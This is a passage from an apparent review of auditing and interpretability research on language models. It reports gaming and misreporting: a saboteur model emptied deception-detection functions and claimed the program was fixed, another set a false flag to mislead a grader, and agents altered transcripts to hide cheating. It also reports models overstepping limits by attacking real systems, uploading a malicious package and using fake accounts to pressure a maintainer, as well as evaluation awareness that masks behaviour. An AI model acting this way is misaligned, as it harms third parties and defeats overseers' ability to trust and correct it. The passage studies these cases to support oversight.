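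An audit published in January 2026 lost evidence in a similar way, and a person recovered it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work to sabotage the company. They generated the training examples by instructing a model to commit sabotage, then removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning. None of the saboteurs was trained to hide from auditors. The audit also included two harmless models.

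An automated agent tested all five models with about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, the same job he does in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. He classified all five models correctly. He was over 97% confident about each saboteur and gave each harmless model a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that the program was fixed.

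The agent's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

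Bowman got everything right in this audit without white-box tools, while Team 4 failed after questioning the chocolate model for at least 70 researcher-hours. But their tasks were very different, because Bowman had to find models that sometimes did obvious damage, and Team 4 had to explain why a model with mostly harmless quirks behaved as it did. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a saboteur would be much harder to catch if it made its work only slightly worse, in ways that looked like honest mistakes. A saboteur that recognised the audit could also behave well until the audit ended.

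### When explanations are missing or false

Success in an audit can come from getting a model to talk, even when the auditor has a white-box tool. Zhong and colleagues built Pando's models, some truthful about their hidden rules, some silent and some misleading, to separate the two. They also derived a limit on how much a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Conditional mutual information measures how much information the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new input, for a perfect predictor that already knows the input, the decisions the auditor has seen, and the model's explanation. If it is 0.02 in natural units, the tool can raise the predictor's accuracy by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule behind the decisions, the mutual information is zero, and even a perfect reading of the model's internals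 can't improve the prediction.

Reading truthful explanations raised the auditing agent's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, and reading false ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%.

The methods that measure how sensitive a decision is to each fact added only 3 to 5 points of accuracy, but they identified which facts mattered better than that gain suggests. When models gave no explanation, the best of these methods reached 78.4% on a score that accounts for both missed facts and wrongly named ones, compared with 61.6% for the agent with examples alone. But knowing that a decision depends on a risk estimate doesn't reveal the threshold, and rules based on four facts have many thresholds. Every method was only about 57% to 61% accurate on those rules. The best method helped most when examples were scarce, adding about 10 points of accuracy when the agent had only three.

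The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It ran 78 experiments, many using SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals. It beat the best existing method by only one or two points and found no new kind of signal.

The poor results for SAEs and vocabulary lenses in Pando may not carry over to hidden objectives. Pando tests whether a tool can tell which concepts a model uses, and hardly tests whether it can discover a concept the prompt doesn't mention. Every prompt names all ten facts, so a tool that lists active concepts will find all of them whether or not they affect the decision. In the chocolate model, "reward" stood out because the prompt had nothing to do with rewards.

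### Do planted goals resemble goals that arise in training?

Nobody has a collection of models that developed hidden goals on their own and whose goals researchers know for certain. Every success rate in this section therefore comes from tests on models that someone tried to give a goal, or at least a flaw.

The main reason to doubt these tests is that the training often states the planted goal explicitly. The invented documents discuss the chocolate model's objective openly, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably made the model more likely to talk about the objective and made the related features easier to find. The model mentioned reward-model errors in 2.4% of samples even when the prompt was empty. A goal that developed gradually from many kinds of training data might never be stated anywhere.

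In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were substantially easier to find when the team had taught them with documents than with conversations, so an audit's result depends partly on how the model was trained. The saboteurs' training may also have made them easier to catch. When the researchers gave one of them only the words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. They suspect that this was a side effect of training on answers from a model instructed to commit sabotage. A model that became a saboteur in another way might never write such a plan.

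The chocolate model's flaw is plausible, however. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that leading models are known to exploit errors in reward models, which contributes to their flattery of users. Anthropic argues that a model that knows enough about its graders' errors could learn to pursue the grades themselves, even if it understood that its developers wanted something else. Once the chocolate model has learned its objective, it also exploits errors it never practised on, as a model with a naturally acquired goal presumably would.

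The coding model is even closer to a natural case, because nobody trained its broader misbehaviour, which developed in tasks that developers really use. But the model had been given documents describing how to cheat, so it only partly answers the objection.

Zhong and colleagues defend unrealistic tests differently, arguing that a tool's failure on one is still informative. If a tool fails on a small model with a simple rule, it probably won't work on a harder problem. This is convincing as long as the test really is easier than the real task. That is less clear for the chocolate model and AuditBench, where the developers trained the models specifically to deny their behaviour. A model that acquired a goal by accident might have had no such training, and might admit to the goal when asked. But a more capable model might hide its goal better than any of these do.

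The NLA agents' 12% to 15% success rate could overestimate or underestimate how often they would succeed with a naturally acquired goal. Comparisons between tools on the same model are more informative, though they too can change with the planting method. Anthropic wants future test models to acquire their objectives more gradually from ordinary training. But researchers would then have less control over how a goal develops, so they would be less certain of the right answer when they grade the audit.

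## Reading motives in released models

Nobody plants the motives of a commercial model, so an investigator who thinks they have found one has no known answer to check it against and must look for other supporting evidence. They can try a second tool that works differently, edit the prompt to remove a suspected cause, steer the activations to see whether the behaviour changes, or search the training data for examples that could have taught it. These checks are most convincing when the finding predicts something the investigator hasn't seen yet, because the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

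### Three cases from Anthropic's audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate. In one transcript, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word probably wasn't the trigger, because the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

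They also counted the languages named in the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The language the model ended up using appeared well before the switch. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the NLA wasn't just prone to mentioning foreign languages.

The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, though very little in the prompt supported this. This made the researchers suspect the training data. If someone had translated the prompts in some examples into English but left the answers in the original language, a model trained on them would learn to guess the original language and reply in it. The researchers later found training examples like this. This corroboration is impressive because the NLA had led them to a specific guess that could easily have been wrong. Retraining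 the model without the faulty examples would show whether they caused all of the switching.

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored its tools' output. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions told it to report results accurately, but also presented the tool's output as hidden from the user, so Opus could have been deceiving the user deliberately.

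The NLA's descriptions suggested a more ordinary explanation: Opus had computed 491 itself and used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph, which traces how features affect one another, supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The graph doesn't depend on a language model's description of an activation, so the two methods are unlikely to share an error.

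We can learn less about intent from the graph. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the wrong result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think Opus noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and hadn't planned to deceive. This is plausible, but it assumes the NLA would have picked up an earlier plan. In a different evaluation, Opus wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of the activations right next to those words didn't mention the suspicion.

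The third case involves Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). A training task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and described the variable as a trick to mislead it, although the model's written output didn't mention a grader.

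The script supports this reading, since it's hard to see what purpose the false variable serves other than to convince somebody. But the verbaliser could have inferred the grader from an activation that encoded only a macro and a false label. The team's steering experiment with the formula that rewarded even numbers gives the reading some support, because it suggests that an unspoken thought about reward can drive a model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 also gave even numbers more often when the formula offered a larger reward, but that was a different model in an artificial task.

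### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Opus behaved well because it recognised that the scenario was constructed, the result is little evidence of how it would treat a real engineer.

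Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this is by running the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. Another model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

Anthropic reports signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary chats that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced awareness.

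These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule, which counts a transcript as aware if the description of any one of 50 tokens mentions a test. They don't measure how often the model believes it is being tested, or how strongly. If each token independently had a 0.5% chance of such a description, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens, and 39% with 100. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, Opus voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the random tokens usually missed the few relevant words in a very long response.

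The comparison between tests and ordinary use is more informative because the same rule applies to both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it by having Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

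They also steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. This is a weaker check than the rewriting, because when the NLA's descriptions mention testing after such steering, that may show only that the NLA can detect the added vector.

Later models seem to have more of this awareness. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator that uses interpretability tools to review transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos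 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the NLA's 16% and 26%, which come from different transcripts and a different standard.

The main complaint in cheema's post is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. That seems fair, because the audit's results would mean very different things if the model became more careful in 43% of audits than if it only added a remark about the scenario.

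An outside test suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The results are very tentative, by peralice's own account, and being told about a test isn't the same as suspecting one, but the test does measure a change in behaviour, which the internal score does not.

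### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing what the developers wanted. The macro case is an example, but running an NLA on millions of transcripts to find others is too expensive. Reading the model's chain of thought isn't always enough to find them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, and some tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

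In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, which proposes linear probes as a monitor that needs less compute. The researchers found a direction in activation space by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To see what the direction represents, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. The direction therefore seems to represent a fairly general idea of gaming a measure, not just a quirk of the code examples.

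Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks. It defines reward hacking broadly, including copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. The probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

That makes the probes promising as a warning system, but the claim that models "know" they are cheating needs more support, because the internet passages activated the direction in a model that was only reading about cheating. Chalmers's distinction between representing an outcome and aiming at it applies here too, so an alarm is a reason to look at the agent's actions but is not enough to conclude that it cheated. It would help to know how the probes respond when an agent considers a shortcut and then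 rejects it.

### What internals added to the incident investigations

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic said at the time that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

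In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

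When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise such evidence, but something about the situation stopped it from doing so.

Anthropic then reran the model from selected points with edited evidence. When Anthropic added more signs of a real internet just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model's stated belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behaviour. It abandoned that way of uploading the package only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the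 host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

The white-box evidence suggested something similar but was much weaker. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real. For instance, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, a description referred to a real one. Anthropic also used the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

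Neither result shows that the model represented the truth internally. A verbaliser trained mostly on ordinary text might label a payment page "real" only because most payment pages are. Running the same analysis on a model in an actual simulation would show how often the verbaliser makes that mistake.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions, and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the description may just summarise the text. For an internal research model involved in another incident, Anthropic found stable signs in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on with its task, and no reliable sign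 in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own. It trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less sure about reruns and interpretability. That ranking is a bit awkward because the chain of thought misled the company in July. It also misled one of the company's monitors, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. In this investigation, the reruns with edited evidence seem more informative than the chain of thought or the activations, because they measured what the model did when its apparent reason for acting changed.

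### A motive for one act or a standing goal

Most of this evidence concerns why a model did something on one occasion. In the macro case, the model was apparently trying to mislead a grader about one script. A single transcript can't show that the model has a goal of pleasing graders across unrelated tasks, even if the description of its motive is clear.

In the incidents, the models seem to have been trying to finish their assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of other goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. An experiment on the internal research model supports this. When its original target shut down automatically midway through the task, the model went looking for it and attacked unrelated systems. Anthropic reran the transcript with an instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of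 discovering that the target was gone. A model whose goal was to break into systems for its own sake would presumably have been less likely to stop.

But a tendency to finish tasks at other people's expense can persist across situations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. All of these were cybersecurity exercises, so they show a recurring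 tendency within one kind of work.

AISI's researchers studied Mythos 5's behaviour and stated reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

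Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Internal measurements could help decide between these explanations, but only if they show how much that awareness changes a model's behaviour.

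Developers already include some evidence from models' internals in their safety documents. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability indicates it is aware at the time that they are transgressive. Yet the company's audits before release did not warn of misbehaviour as severe as the incidents. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

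In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the "low" risk rating for the 5.2 models, but describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. With only the report, a reviewer can judge the company's argument but can't repeat the measurements behind it. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let its employees share confidential information.

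## Forecasting behaviour from a model's internals

Most investigations of released models explain something the model has already done, and an investigator can keep adjusting an explanation until it fits. A forecaster has to commit to a prediction before seeing what the model does, so forecasting is a stricter test of whether someone understands the model.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast counts in favour of interpretability only if the forecaster makes it before the behaviour happens. Watching activation along a persona vector (a direction that tracks a trait such as sycophancy) rise while a model writes a flattering reply wouldn't qualify. The inputs should also differ from those the forecaster has studied, because a model's past answers are already a good guide to its answers on similar inputs. Finally, the forecaster should do better than someone who forecasts the same cases from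 the model's outputs alone, since otherwise the internals added nothing.

In this invented example, two auditors forecast whether a coding model will cheat on each of five new tasks. One has only the model's past outputs, which show cheating on 20% of tasks, so this auditor forecasts a 20% chance for each new task. The other reads the model's activations at the end of each task's instructions, before the model starts work.

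| New task | Did the model cheat? | Forecast from outputs | Forecast from internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. The auditor with outputs scores (2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.28. The auditor with internals scores (0.04 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.18, despite two large errors. Forecasting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, better than the auditor with outputs. The past outputs were misleading because the model cheated twice as often on the new tasks as it had before. With only five tasks, the gap between the auditors could easily be luck.

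The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts over exaggerated ones. If the true probability of cheating is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f = q.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should expect predictions like these from any account of a model's internals. In one of its examples, a finding inside a machine translation model might mean that the model tracks gender directly, or that it tracks profession as a stand-in for gender. Other researchers could reproduce the evidence for either reading, so they can only tell which is right by testing the readings' different predictions on new kinds of data.

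### Brackets and unicorns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. As in CoinRun, the training data fitted two rules. Every valid string was properly nested, like (()()), and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models got at least 99% right on held-out strings of the same kind.

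The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in an order that breaks the nesting rule, such as `)(`. A model that only counts brackets accepts these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them. The researchers wanted to predict which rule each model would follow, using only its activations on the familiar strings.

The researchers looked at which positions each attention head attends to at the end of a string. In a badly nested string, some positions come after more closing brackets than opening ones. Some heads reliably gave these "violations" either more attention than all other positions or less than all others. The researchers predicted that a model would check nesting if at least one of its heads did this on 80% or more of the relevant strings.

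Among the 180 models with two or three layers, this prediction was right for 96% of the models it picked out, and it picked out 68% of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can balance brackets with almost uniform attention, which may explain some of the misses. Both figures come from the population in which the researchers had studied the heads, so they also tested forecasts on held-out models. They compared the head rule with general attention statistics and with a forecaster that used only training settings, namely the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

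| Basis of the forecast | AUROC, random held-out models | AUROC, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

You don't need to look inside a new model if you already know how similarly trained models turned out, but the internals became useful when nobody had seen a model with those settings before. Only six combinations of settings had enough variety to score, so 0.73 is a rough figure. The comparison also lacks a forecaster who saw only the outputs, though such a forecaster would have had very little to work with, because the models gave nearly identical answers on familiar strings.

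Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 did something that neither rule predicts. They judged the new strings almost entirely by their first bracket, accepting any that began with an opening one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it fails on half of the invalid examples there. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs. The head rule correctly implied that these models wouldn't check nesting, but it didn't predict what they would do instead. An auditor trying to decide which of two suspected goals a model has could similarly miss that it has a third.

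The researchers repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, but the two rules give different questions for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". If a model had a head that attended to the main verb on familiar sentences, the researchers could predict that it would move the main verb on new ones. This prediction was correct for 76% of the models with such a head, and it identified 85% of the models that moved the main verb.

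Knowing whether a model has such a head improves the forecast only slightly. Since 59 of the models had one, the percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 followed the main-verb rule. Predicting that rule for every model would have been right about 67% of the time, and using the head raises this to about 72%.

### A good sign that isn't a cause

Li and colleagues also tested whether the bracket heads cause the behaviour they predict, by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that always favour violations followed the nesting rule less after this change, so those heads did support the rule. Models with the more common "sign-matching" heads, which favour violations only if the string ends on one, followed the rule more closely after the change, so these heads worked against the rule even though their presence was a good predictor of it.

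A forecaster can use an attention head that predicts a behaviour even if the head doesn't cause it, just as geneticists can use red hair to predict how someone will respond to painkillers without thinking that hair colour affects the response. But anyone who wanted to remove the behaviour would have a serious problem, since deleting the head could strengthen it.

Tests on familiar inputs might not have revealed this. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on the familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects there were only weakly related to its large effects on the new strings. But Li and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which features that cause a model's behaviour on familiar inputs predicted its errors on unfamiliar ones better than other features did, so a causal test may still help in choosing what to base a forecast on.

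The method needs a population of comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs someone has already checked, and this is the harder obstacle to using it in an audit. A developer about to release a large model has only that model and perhaps a few predecessors. The researchers also knew which two rules to distinguish before they looked for attention heads.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Researchers could instead train a network to find the useful patterns itself. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did this at Transluce, an AI research organisation, using Llama 3.1 8B as the model under study. Their tool has two parts:

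1. The encoder compares an activation a with 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, and keeps the 16 that score highest. It then combines them into a new vector:

   a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

TopK sets every score except the highest 16 to zero. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, then receives these vectors and a question about the model, and writes an answer.

The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts must be useful for many different questions. A person can also read the list of concepts to see what information the decoder received, although the labels take some interpretation. For example, when Llama inferred that one user was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

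To train the tool, the researchers first cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. Llama read the first 32, the encoder received Llama's activations for the last 16 of those, and the decoder had to predict the final 16 tokens. This stage therefore teaches the tool to predict how the web text continues, rather than what Llama would write. Using Llama's own predictions as the target gave similar but slightly worse results. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

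The experiment closest to a forecast involved jailbreaks. The researchers took 50 harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and disguised each in three ways. They gave the decoder Llama's activations from the prompt, but not from the reply, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. When the disguise was a story about a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time. No other method exceeded 30%, including asking Llama directly or using LatentQA, a similar decoder trained without the short list of 16 concepts. With a more complicated disguise, removing the list more than tripled the success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out important information.

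This experiment can't measure false alarms. Huang and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded in getting harmful instructions, so a decoder that mentioned a harmful act every time would have scored 100%. The requests were also written in the prompts, where a stronger model could have read them without using activations. A proper forecasting test would include failed jailbreaks and score the decoder on distinguishing them from successful ones. Pando's tests did compare predictions with those of an auditor that saw only outputs, and the best white-box methods helped only slightly.

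In another experiment, the researchers asked Llama for something like the 9,973rd prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". Llama used the hint, but when asked about shortcuts, it tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, though it worked best without the short list.

The concepts can also partly check the decoder's more surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases. This is weak support, because the concept's label also covers tokens such as full stops, which appear in almost any text. The support is stronger for Llama's mistake of calling 9.11 bigger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date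 concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

More training data made the tool better at these tasks, but the quality of its concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts overtook it on that measure.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every hundred million prompts. Ten thousand test prompts would almost certainly not trigger it, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service that handles a billion prompts daily.

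The Brier score is no help with events this rare. If the true probability is one in a billion and someone forecasts one in 100,000, the penalty is only about 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore used a score that depends on the ratio of the true probability q to the forecast f:

loss = q/f − ln(q/f) − 1

A forecast ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This suits safety work, where underestimating is usually worse than overestimating.

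Researchers gave random strings of tokens to small language models with up to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The researchers found these by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls.

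One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution S chosen to make the rare output common, then corrects for the change:

probability = average over x from S of [ hit(x) × D(x)/S(x) ]

D(x) is the probability of an input x under the original distribution, and hit(x) is 1 if x produces the target token and 0 otherwise. If a fifth of the samples are hits, and each hit is 10,000 times less likely under D than under S, the estimate is 0.2/10,000, or one in 50,000.

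The other approach extrapolates from activations. Its best version splits each recorded activation into a part along one direction that matters for the target token, and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones. It estimates the target token's probability as the share of artificial activations that produce it. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only approximately true.

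Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy if you treat the outputs as random.

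The follow-up paper *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) complicates the ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token, so it gives an estimate of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton had handled this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu use a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

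The newer estimator moves towards the rare event in stages. It starts with a large set of plausible activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the survivors, shifts the copies slightly and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Both methods also rely on artificial activations that may not correspond to any real text.

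In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output without running it on samples. They calculated how each layer's weights change the mean, spread and finer shape of the distribution of activations. Using about as much compute as running 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities 100 times too small for that many samples to detect, with an error under 30%. But the networks were simple and had random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues consider trained networks a key unsolved challenge.

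The approach most ready for real chat models may be to combine steering with sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sample 1,000 replies to a query, and reweight them to estimate how often the unsteered model would give a harmful reply. This had a much lower error than ordinary sampling, especially for the rarest behaviours. The method only works for a given query, so it doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know which prompts are dangerous.

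### Extrapolating from outputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival method that doesn't use interpretability. The researchers measure the probability that each test query produces a bad output, which is small but above zero even for queries the model nearly always refuses. They found that the highest probability in a set grows predictably with the number of queries. If p is that highest probability, each tenfold increase in queries tends to multiply −ln p by about the same factor.

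Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries works once in 100,000 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000. If p is the success rate, −ln p falls from 11.5 to 9.2, which is 0.8 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.8 for each further tenfold increase in queries gives 7.4 for 10,000 queries and 5.9 for 100,000, or success rates of about one in 1,600 and one in 360. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

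Researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models with queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the queries differed in the instructions given to the model. Across different test sizes, the method underestimated the misuse risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

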